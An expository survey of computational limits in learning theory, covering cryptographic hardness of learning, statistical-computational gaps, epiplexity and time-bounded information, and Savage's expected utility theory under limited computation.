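Noise makes even very simple rules harder to learn. A conjunction, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, is easy to learn from clean data. When no conjunction fits perfectly and the learner has to come close to the best one, the fastest published method used to take time 2^(√n), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Columbia University's *The Theory Group Wins Big at STOC 2026* reports an improvement to 2^(n^(1/3)), which is still far from polynomial.

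Several encryption schemes rely on the assumption that noisy parity is hard, but no one has derived that assumption from P ≠ NP. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central open question whether randomly chosen instances are hard whenever the worst ones are. The paper proves a partial result for noise rates that shrink as n grows, assuming that two problems about a single error-correcting code are both hard. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not threaten the hardness of noisy parity when examples are plentiful, because the exponent in its bound grows faster than the n/log n of the method from 2000. On balance, work in 2026 left the assumption slightly better supported.

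### Learning as code-breaking

Improper learning makes 3-term DNF efficiently learnable, but Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that almost certainly no form of answer does the same for small circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Their proof uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it.

An attacker can encrypt random messages with the public key to get any number of pairs of ciphertext and message. The attacker labels each ciphertext with the last bit of its message and gives these labeled examples to a learner. Someone with the private key can compute the labels with a small circuit, so the true rule belongs to the class of small circuits. A learner for that class would therefore output a program that predicts the last bit from the ciphertext alone. For RSA, the best-known system of this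 kind, predicting that bit even slightly better than chance is enough to recover whole messages.

Any fast program that predicts the bit breaks the code, whatever form the learner's answer takes. Lack of data is not the obstacle, because a 2,048-bit RSA key has a private exponent of at most 2,048 bits, so by the sample bound about 14,000 examples are enough for 90% accuracy. Kearns and Valiant extended the result to logical formulas and to neural networks with only a few layers by including some precomputed powers of the ciphertext in each example, which left little of the decryption to compute.

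These theorems depend on the security of the encryption behind them, which was much in the news in the autumn of 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents found two ways to make 1,024-bit RSA keys easier to attack, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* (2026) calls rumors of a general break unfounded and attributes the factoring of two more challenge numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, to brute force. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said in early December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, but without an "immediate and widespread threat". Kearns and Valiant's argument assumes only that the computation needed to break RSA grows faster than any polynomial in the key length, and easier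 attacks at one length do not contradict that assumption.

Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum method for factoring in 1994, so a hardness proof based on RSA does not cover a learner with a large quantum computer. In 2006, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov gave a proof that does, based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They showed that a fast learner for rules of the form "yes if the point is on the right side of all these planes" could be used to solve a lattice problem that researchers believe is hard even for quantum computers. A neural network with one hidden layer can express such rules.

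In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient. Its running time is n^O(log n) for a fixed number of components, much less than expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes the attack as "galactic" in scale because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard keys. Other attacks need no quantum computer and build on the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), a document mostly written by ChatGPT, presents one of these and concludes that it has no practical crossover point.

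Klivans and Sherstov's proof uses lattices without this structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems built from such lattices, and CIRG counts the report as meaningful evidence for those systems' security. So the more general of the two hardness results also has the stronger support.

### Buying speed with data

In the examples so far, a problem was either easy or apparently hopeless. Many statistical problems fall in between, because a fast method exists but needs far more data than a slow one. This difference in the amount of data needed is called a statistical-computational gap.

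Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet gave the first well-known proof of such a gap in 2013, for sparse principal component analysis. For example, a laboratory might measure the activity of 10,000 genes in each patient to find out whether some group of 20 varies together. Ignoring constants, an exhaustive search needs about k ln p patients, where k is the size of the group and p is the number of genes. That is about 180 patients, but the search has to check 4 × 10⁶¹ groups. The fast methods that Berthet and Rigollet considered need about k² ln p patients, or 3,700.

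Berthet and Rigollet proved that a fast method that did much better would also solve the planted clique problem, at least if it worked for slightly more types of noise than the usual bell curve. The problem starts with a random network in which each pair of points is linked with probability one half. Someone then secretly chooses a group of points and links all of them to one another, and the task is to find that group. In a network of a million points, chance alone produces fully linked groups of at most about 40, so an exhaustive search would find a planted group of 60. But that search would have to go through about 10¹⁹² groups of 40, and the known polynomial-time methods need a planted group of around 1,000, the square root of the number of points.

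*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) describes a problem in which data and time can be traded almost continuously. The aim is to recover n hidden bits from noisy parity equations that each involve k of the bits. For k = 4, Mao's method takes about n^D steps and needs on the order of n²/D equations at a given noise level. Doubling D halves the data needed and roughly squares the running time. With unlimited computation, on the order of n equations would be enough.

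The evidence for these gaps is weaker than the evidence that NP-hard problems are hard. Planted clique could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP, because it concerns typical networks rather than worst-case ones. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was never the reason for thinking it hard, since a known method solves it in n^O(log n) steps. The case for its hardness rests on proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail. One popular heuristic is to treat a problem as hard if no low-degree polynomial of the data can detect the hidden pattern. Rares-Darius Buhai and colleagues disproved one formal version of that heuristic in 2025 with a specially built counterexample. The heuristic still agrees with experience on the standard problems, including Mao's, but the autumn's results were a reminder that the failure of known methods proves little about whether a problem is hard.

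### Why neural networks learned anyway

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit neural network is NP-hard, and the cryptographic results apply to networks of modest depth, whatever form the learner's answer takes. Engineers still trained much larger networks using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. Gradient descent has no general guarantee of finding a good solution, but in practice it usually finds one.

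Part of the reason is that engineers do not insist on proper learning. In 2014 Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir generated data with a small network and trained other networks to imitate it. Networks of the same size had trouble, but networks several times larger learned easily. As with 3-CNF, a larger class made the search easier. But the cryptographic results rule out a fast learner of any size, so images and text must also be easier to learn than ciphertext in some way.

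The sample bound also seemed to fail in the opposite direction. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. It reached nearly 90% accuracy on new photographs. If each weight takes 32 bits, ln |H| is about 37 million, and solving the sample bound for ε gives an error of at most 730. This is true but useless, since an error rate can never exceed 1, and theorists call such bounds vacuous.

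Zhang and colleagues also replaced the labels with random ones, and the same network memorized all 50,000. Because the network can fit even random labels, no bound that depends only on the class of functions it can represent will explain why it did well on the real ones. Counting those functions more tightly would not change this.

One response is to replace the size of the class with the weight of the particular rule that training found. If every rule h has a prior weight w(h), fixed before anyone sees the data, and the weights sum to at most 1, the same calculation shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule that fits the data has an error of at most

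(ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Suppose the weights favor short descriptions, as Solomonoff's do. If someone can compress the trained network to 5,000 bits and it still fits the 50,000 photographs, its error is at most about 7%. A network that has memorized random labels needs a description of at least 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information, and its bound is above 2. The new bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the old one could not do.

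Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that bounds of this type, which are decades old, account for most of what people find puzzling about deep learning. The same year, Marc Finzi and colleagues applied them to language models and showed that the bounds become tighter as models grow, if the training data grows in proportion. These are real guarantees, but we can calculate them only after training and compressing the network. They also don't explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks.

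Other researchers look for the answer in the networks themselves. Mingard's finding about random weights is one piece of evidence for a built-in bias toward simple functions. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, explains mathematically how such a bias could arise. For example, if a model predicts y as a × b × x and the true answer is always zero, the model is correct whenever a or b is zero, whatever the value of the other, so many settings give the same predictions. Watanabe's formulas show that the two parameters together add about as much to the expected loss as one ordinary parameter would. In a large network, such redundancy could make the effective number of parameters far smaller than the actual number. However, the theory describes an average over all plausible weights, and it is not clear how closely gradient descent approximates that average.

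Many theorists would say that there was never a conflict to explain. A worst-case theorem rules out a fast method that learns every rule in a class under every distribution, which leaves open whether a fast method can learn from photographs. Anyone who took the theorem as a reason to avoid neural networks was adding an assumption about natural data that it does not contain.

Gradient descent fails on data that lacks helpful structure. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks on noiseless parity in 2017, and the networks did no better than guessing once there were around 30 features, although Gaussian elimination solves that problem almost instantly. Even the parity of all but one of the relevant features matches the label only half the time, so the gradient contains almost no information about which way to go. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues showed that networks do much better when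 the label also depends on smaller combinations of the same features, since the learner can then find them a few at a time.

The theorists' reply seems logically correct, but it leaves the theory of little use to engineers. To predict which tasks a network will learn, they would need a mathematical description of how natural data differs from parity and ciphertext, and nobody has one that covers more than artificial examples like Abbe's.

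## Information theory and the limited observer

Information theory measures how much a set of data can tell an observer, but the measures that Shannon introduced in 1948 assume that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, a photograph encrypted with a known public key is exactly as informative as the original, so these measures do not capture how photographs differ from ciphertext.

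### Entropy and the data processing inequality

The entropy of a random quantity X, in bits, is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of X. It is the average log loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. H(Y | X) is the average loss that remains when someone predicts Y after seeing X. The reduction is the mutual information,

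I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The data processing inequality is I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for every function t. Anyone who has X can compute t(X), so t(X) cannot contain more information about Y than X does. This is a real limit in communication, because no processing at the receiving end can restore information that noise has destroyed.

The data processing inequality suggests that people gain nothing by transforming their data or generating more from what they already have. Yet Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that synthetic data improves language models, and that AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing only against itself. The resulting network has tens of millions of parameters, but by both Shannon's measure and Kolmogorov complexity AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training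 program is short.

### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

The inequality is misleading here because anything an observer could eventually work out counts as already known. Pseudorandom generators show how large the difference can be. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. They do exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

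Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits. The output has an entropy of at most 128 bits, because there are only 2¹²⁸ seeds. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most the combined length of the seed and the generator's code. An observer with unlimited computation could try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, keep the one that matches the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest perfectly. At 10¹⁸ seeds a second, that would take about 11 trillion years. An observer who cannot wait that long loses about one bit on every prediction, or about a million bits in all. That loss is nearly 8,000 times the 128-bit entropy bound, which ignores computation.

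Including running time in the score, as Levin's Kt does, would not help, because the generator is fast and even ten million steps would add only 23 bits. The short description exists, but finding it from the output takes far too long.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, kept the form of Shannon's definitions but restricted the observer to a chosen set of predictors, V. Each predictor f takes x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every y, and the observer must always have the option of ignoring x. The usable information is

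I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of log₂ 1/f[x](y) that any f in V achieves, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without x. If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information.

For example, let x be two fair coin tosses and let y be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The mutual information between x and y is one bit. If V contains only predictors that look at a single toss, the usable information is zero, because neither toss alone helps to predict y. If a program first replaces x with a bit that records whether the tosses differ, the usable information rises to one bit. Similarly, decrypting a message makes its contents usable to a reader, though Shannon's measure does not change.

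Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that nothing is violated, since processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about words. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, but it should not be used to judge what a limited learner can gain.

The restriction also makes information easier to estimate. Shannon's mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove a PAC-style bound, and for typical families the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N samples. However, someone has to choose the target y in advance, and the measure does not account for the effort of finding a good predictor or for how much structure that predictor contains.

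### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues measure that structure directly. For a time limit T, they consider all programs P that can compute the probability of any possible data set, and generate samples, within T steps. They then choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

A two-part message describes the data X by giving a model, P*, followed by the data encoded with the model's help. The length of the model, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the epiplexity, or learnable structure. The expected length of the encoded data, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, or apparent randomness. A million coin tosses have almost no structure and a million bits of randomness, while an endless repetition of 01 has very little of either.

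A polynomial-time observer provably sees nearly n bits of randomness and almost no structure in the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator. Suppose a fast program P could save 20 bits on a string by giving it a probability of at least 2^−(n−20). Since probabilities sum to 1, P can do this for at most 2^(n−20) strings, so a truly random string has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If the generator's outputs were among them noticeably more often, P would give a fast test for telling those outputs from random strings, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. Adding up the possible savings of every size shows that P saves hardly more than one bit on average. A longer model would therefore add more bits to the description than it saved.

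Searching over all programs is intractable, so the researchers use neural networks and estimate how much information training put into them. The simpler method, prequential coding, uses the area between the training loss curve and the final loss as the estimate. If the loss falls linearly from 10 to 4 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, or three million bits. The area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it falls at once.

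This estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and does not guarantee that the implied program is fast enough. Requential coding is more rigorous. It trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and records only the information needed to pick out each sample, given what the student already predicts. Anyone with this code can rebuild the student in a known time. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank data sets similarly.

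### Three classical statements, reversed

Shannon's theory implies that a deterministic calculation cannot increase information. For a limited observer, however, the generator turns 128 bits of randomness into nearly a million, and other calculations create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Each rule takes only eight bits to write down, but the results differed greatly from rule to rule.

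| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | falls almost at once | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | does not fall | high | almost none |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

In classical information theory, the order in which two variables are observed does not affect their total entropy, so H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y). Order does matter for a limited observer, since multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. If one-way permutations (one-way functions that only rearrange the possible values) exist, the total loss in the hard order exceeds the loss in the easy one by more than any fixed multiple of log n. In that case, a fast model that is accurate in the easy direction and also makes predictions in the hard direction must violate Bayes'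 theorem for some values.

Order also mattered for chess games. Networks that saw the final position before the moves had a higher loss than networks that saw the moves first, but they acquired more structure. After further training on 50,000 examples, the position-first networks were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

The last reversal concerns the idea that a model can learn no more than is contained in the process that generated its data. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. In one experiment, the researchers applied four steps of rule 30 to rows of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The measured structure grew with the number of hidden cells, although hiding them takes almost no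 extra code. Unlike the first two reversals, this one rests on experiments and a conjecture.

More computing power can also reduce the structure an observer needs. On rule 54, networks that predicted the final state directly acquired more structure as their compute grew, probably by learning how the moving patterns collide. Above a certain amount of compute, networks that wrote out intermediate states did better, and the measured structure dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the short rule. Chess has the same two kinds of solution. The minimax program is short but too slow to use, while AlphaZero's network takes far longer to describe but can choose a move quickly.

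### Whether more structure means better learning

Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, using a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. They found the most structure in text and the least in images, where more than 99% of the information was random detail. They suggest that the greater structure in text helps explain why training on it transfers so well to other tasks, but they stress that the structure a model acquires may be irrelevant to a particular task.

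Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the link between epiplexity and generalisation "largely untested" and test it directly. Across five text collections, epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on other tasks, but five points are very few. They also built a method that selects training data for high epiplexity. With 1.3 billion parameters, models trained on this data averaged 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. With 124 million parameters, the figures were 39.5%, 39.4% and 38.7%, so the advantage over the earlier method shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points.

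*PRECOCIAL* (2026) measures the epiplexity of programs that generate synthetic training data. Programs with higher epiplexity generally led to better predictions of Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But in two of three automated searches for good programs, the final program gave better results than an intermediate one with higher epiplexity. Epiplexity seems more useful for comparing broad sources of data than for choosing between similar ones.

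### Work-bounded complexity

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes the trade-off between information and computation as a curve. The work-bounded complexity K(w) is the length of the shortest input that lets a given system reach its target in at most w units of work.

Suppose a system is looking for a 40-bit password and can test one candidate per unit of work. It receives the first few bits as a hint and tries every continuation in order, and the right one comes last. With a single test, the hint has to contain all 40 bits. With 1,024 tests, 30 bits are enough, and with 2⁴⁰ tests, about a trillion, the system needs no hint. In general, for n bits,

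K(w) = n − ⌊log₂ w⌋,

so each doubling of the work saves one bit. Given the password test, the Kolmogorov complexity of the password is a small constant, because a fixed program can carry out the whole search.

The definition is sound, but for a single string on the reference machine it reduces to an older idea, time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. It therefore does not capture pseudorandomness, because the seed is a short input that quickly produces the million bits. K(w) leaves out the work of finding that seed, unless the analyst counts the search as part of the system's task. Sunehag's main addition is to separate the machine that measures description length from the system that does the work. For example, adding an endgame table to a chess program reduces the work it needs to find a move but does not change the move's reference complexity.

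### What the time limit costs

Epiplexity lacks the protection that the invariance theorem gives Kolmogorov complexity against a change of machine. It is the length of the program with the smallest total, counting both the program's own length and the randomness it leaves, so a small change in program lengths can change which program is chosen. Suppose a 100-bit program leaves 900 bits of randomness and a 600-bit program leaves 399. The totals are 1,000 and 999 bits, so the epiplexity is 600 bits. On a machine where only the longer program changes, growing by two bits, the shorter one has the smaller total and the epiplexity falls to 100 bits, although the smallest total has risen by only one bit. Epiplexity also depends on the time limit, as rule 54 shows, and usable information depends entirely on the choice of predictors.

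Measuring these quantities takes considerable computation. Estimates of epiplexity depend on the network design and how well the researchers tuned the training. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that the more careful method uses about twice the memory and 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method naturally provides a signal that takes little computation and that a network could optimise directly on each batch of data.

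Proven lower bounds on epiplexity are far smaller than the measured values. If one-way functions exist, some sources of n-bit data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, which is only about 40 bits for a trillion bits of data. The proof is a counting argument and does not identify any such source. Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for epiplexity from published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For a trillion tokens of text and ample compute, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 11 gigabytes, but it relies on the prequential method, which tends to give high estimates. A much shorter program might predict the text equally well in the same time, and nobody knows how to prove otherwise.

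## Expected utility theory and agents that know every logical truth

Shannon's measures of information count everything an observer could work out as already known. The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty makes the same assumption about the person choosing. Leonard Savage, the American statistician who set out the theory in 1954, noticed this problem and was still asking how to deal with it in 1967.

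### Savage's theory of choice

In Savage's theory, a state describes everything about the world that is relevant to the decision, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) gives the example of someone who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Suppose that each egg in the omelet is worth 1, washing a saucer subtracts 0.2, and the sixth egg has a 10% chance of being rotten.

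| Act | Utility if the egg is good | Utility if it is rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Break it into a saucer first | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Throw it away | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Savage started from preferences between acts and derived probabilities and utilities from them. The first of his seven postulates requires a person to rank all acts, with ties allowed, so that someone who likes g at least as much as f, and h at least as much as g, also likes h at least as much as f. Another postulate, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two acts depend only on the states in which their consequences differ. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single coherent set of probabilities. These probabilities can be inferred from the person's bets. Someone who would rather win a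 prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry must think that rain is more likely.

The ranking has to cover every function from states to consequences, including acts that nobody could perform. Savage's full description of the omelet problem has two states and six consequences, which makes 36 acts, including an impossible one that produces a six-egg omelet only if the sixth egg is rotten. If each egg in a dozen may be good or rotten, there are 4,096 states, and even with only two possible consequences there are about 10¹²³³ acts. Savage's sixth postulate requires infinitely many states, which one can get by adding an endless series of coin tosses to the description.

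### Small worlds

Acts in this theory are complete policies. "Break it into the bowl" is a family of acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it turns out to be rotten. Savage associated this view with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite view with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first proverb to its limit would mean choosing now a policy that covers every contingency for the rest of one's life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

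Savage responded by applying the theory only to a small world, which ignores most distinctions between states. In one example, Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. The small world treats the convertible as a definite consequence, although its value to Jones depends on uncertain events, such as whether a planned holiday in a warm place works out. Savage could not give a rule for selecting a small world and thought that selecting one might always take judgment and experience.

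A poorly chosen small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones is equally likely to move to Arizona or Alaska, and a convertible is worth 3 in Arizona and 1 in Alaska. A ticket that wins a convertible only if Jones moves to Arizona is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. A convertible is worth 2 on average, so Jones would be just as happy with an ordinary lottery ticket that has a 75% chance of winning one. An analyst who assumes that the convertible has a fixed value would conclude that Jones thinks the probability of moving to Arizona is ¾. Savage thought such a mistake was unlikely in practice, but called the lack of a usable test for it "ground for caution". His condition for avoiding it refers to the full world, which the small world was meant to replace.

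Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that economists have forgotten Savage's restriction and now treat the theory as the only rational way to make any decision, like people who apply flat geometry to the whole earth. He reads the theory as describing the end of a process in which people adjust their gut judgments until they are consistent. Savage went through that process after the economist Maurice Allais pointed out inconsistencies in some of Savage's choices. Nobody can complete it in a world whose possibilities they cannot list. When something unforeseen happens, it is reasonable to think again, and the result may differ from what Bayes' rule would give. Binmore is right that Savage was cautious, though Savage used the words "utterly ridiculous" about planning a whole life in advance. He still considered "Look before you leap" the right subject for the theory,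 because people apply that principle within small worlds.

Chess is hard to classify as a small or large world. *Making decisions in large worlds*, also by Binmore, defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap. Chess is large by that definition, because no player can follow the consequences of every policy. Yet Binmore writes elsewhere that a game counts as a small world almost by definition, and the rules of chess do fit on a few pages and leave no room for unforeseen events. A problem in a small world can be described completely, but solving it may still require far too much computation.

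### A bet on a digit of π

Small worlds do not help when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Savage's list of things a person might be unsure about includes the decimal expansion of π, though he comments that this example is a little anomalous, since anyone could find the digits by thinking hard enough. A mathematical truth holds in every state, so its probability must be 1, and the person in Savage's theory cannot be unsure about any mathematical question that a calculation could settle. This is an instance of logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Savage remarked that such a person would have no reason to study mathematics.

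Anyone who doesn't know every logical truth is incoherent by the theory's own standard. Suppose Ann thinks that 8,051 is probably prime and pays 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is. Since 8,051 = 83 × 97, the ticket pays nothing in any state. Savage counts two acts as the same if they have the same consequences in every state, so buying the ticket is the same act as giving away 60 cents. A bookmaker who can factor numbers can take Ann's money without knowing any more about the world than she does.

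The theory also gives Ann no reason to check. It handles ordinary evidence well. In the omelet example, looking at the egg first raises expected utility from 5.4 to 5.9, so it is worth doing unless washing a saucer lowers utility by more than 0.5. A few minutes of division would likewise have saved Ann 60 cents. But the theory treats her as already certain of every mathematical truth, so the value it assigns to thinking is always zero.

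In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage described a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. If the prize for naming the digit is $10 and the computer time costs $50, a sensible person guesses and expects to win about a dollar. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether doing so would lead to a paradox.

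Savage handled ignorance about cooking by splitting states. Someone who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet can split each state into two, one in which it does and one in which it doesn't. Handling Ann's ignorance about mathematics the same way would require a state in which 8,051 is prime although 83 × 97 = 8,051. Once we admit such states, logic no longer determines which ones belong in the list, and we need some other rule.

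### The cost of coherent probabilities and plans

Coherence takes a lot of computing resources for ordinary questions too. If someone is unsure about 50 yes-or-no questions, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible combinations of answers. A table listing the probability of every combination would fill about nine million gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

Belief networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, avoid the table when each variable depends directly on only a few others. If each of the 50 variables depends on at most three others, 400 numbers are enough to determine the probability of every combination. But calculating the probability of a particular event can still take a very long time, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this is NP-hard. Any 3-SAT formula can be represented by a network in which each variable is a fair coin and one node is true when the coins satisfy every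 clause. (A chain of smaller nodes can check the clauses one at a time.) The probability that this node is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. For the earlier formula with the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", the probability is ⅝.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard, even if estimates of a conditional probability may be wrong by almost ½. Suppose a fast method could estimate, with that accuracy, the probability that x₁ is true given that the formula is satisfied. If the estimate is ½ or more, the real probability is above zero, so a satisfiable formula has a solution in which x₁ is true. If the estimate is below ½, the same reasoning gives a solution in which x₁ is false. A program can fix x₁ accordingly, move on to x₂, and find a solution after n estimates.

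Without the condition, a program can easily estimate the probability by tossing the coins 10,000 times and counting how often they satisfy the formula. The estimate is usually within a percentage point. Conditioning on rare evidence is hard because nearly all the simulated cases contradict the evidence, and the program has to discard them.

Planning is harder still when an agent sees only part of its situation, as in the Tiger game that Veness and colleagues used to test their version of AIXI. A plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, a 30-step plan covers about a billion sequences, and if there are also two possible actions, the number of plans is about 2 to the power of a billion. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected reward over a limited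 number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class and at least as hard as everything in NP.

If the number of steps has no limit, the problem becomes uncomputable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always decide whether some plan will reach a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This is true even though the agent knows all the relevant probabilities from the start, whereas AIXI is uncomputable partly because it has to consider every possible environment. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, a program can still find a plan as close to the best as one likes, because it can ignore the distant future.

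### People and the knapsack problem

Economists often reply that the theory is only about choices, and that people may act as if they maximised expected utility without doing the calculations. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, call this a false defence. They argue that someone whose choices always match the solution to an intractable problem has somehow solved it, which is impossible if the problem is intractable.

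One example is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general. A person has ten items with known values and weights and wants the most valuable set that weighs no more than 265. The best set is items 2, 5 and 8, worth 375. The greedy method, which takes items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight until the next one doesn't fit, yields only 322. The person must also choose three of ten securities. Each security corresponds to one item and pays a dollar if that item is in the best set.

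For comparison, Bossaerts and colleagues consider securities that pay out by chance. Each gives 30 signals that are right 70% of the time. If a security will pay out, it typically gives 21 good signals and 9 bad ones, which moves the odds from even to about 26,000 to 1. In the knapsack version, the person tries random sets and adjusts the probabilities after each one, and the probabilities were still fluctuating after 30 trials. Only 82 sets fill the knapsack so that nothing more fits. If all are equally likely, 30 random draws have about a 31% chance of including the best one, and it takes about 244 draws to reach 95%, so listing all 82 would be quicker.

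This comparison is weaker evidence against Bayes' rule than it seems. The updating rule in the example does not use the true likelihoods, as the paper acknowledges. Also, a person who met Savage's standard would not take samples, because the best set follows logically from the values and weights. The example illustrates the same problem as the digit of π, which is that the theory requires a person to know the answer but ignores the computation needed to find it.

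In an experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts, participants had five minutes for each knapsack problem with 10 to 12 items. The researchers measured difficulty by how many items one had to choose correctly before the greedy method would complete the best set. About 77% of participants found the best set when the greedy method was enough by itself, but only about 7% did when four items had to be chosen correctly first, even though participants put more effort into the harder problems.

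Bossaerts and colleagues also doubt that people always come close to maximising, because many hard problems are also hard to approximate. The knapsack problem is a poor example, since polynomial-time methods can come within any fixed percentage of the best value. But a set that is nearly as valuable as the best one may contain quite different items, so these methods would not help anyone choose the securities.

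### A hard choice with two possible signals

The knapsack problem is hard because there are so many possible sets. Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that a choice can be intractable even with only two states, two actions and two possible signals. In Liu's model, the person knows the exact circuit that turns the true state and some random bits into a signal, much as a firm's accounting procedures turn its finances into a published report. But the person has no table of how probable each signal is in each state.

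Suppose that taking an umbrella gives a utility of 8 in rain and 6 in dry weather, and that going without one gives 1 in rain and 10 in dry weather. The best action then depends on the weather. If the same action were best in both cases, you could ignore any signal about the weather. Liu proves that, unless P = PP, a polynomial-time method can always find the exact best choice only when one action is best whatever the weather. The class PP contains NP and includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a Boolean formula.

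The proof encodes such a formula in the circuit. If a fraction z of all assignments satisfy it, the signal moves the person's beliefs a fraction z of the way from a point where one action is best to a point where another is best. The circuit is built so that the best action changes exactly halfway between these points, so anyone who knows the best action can tell whether z is above ½.

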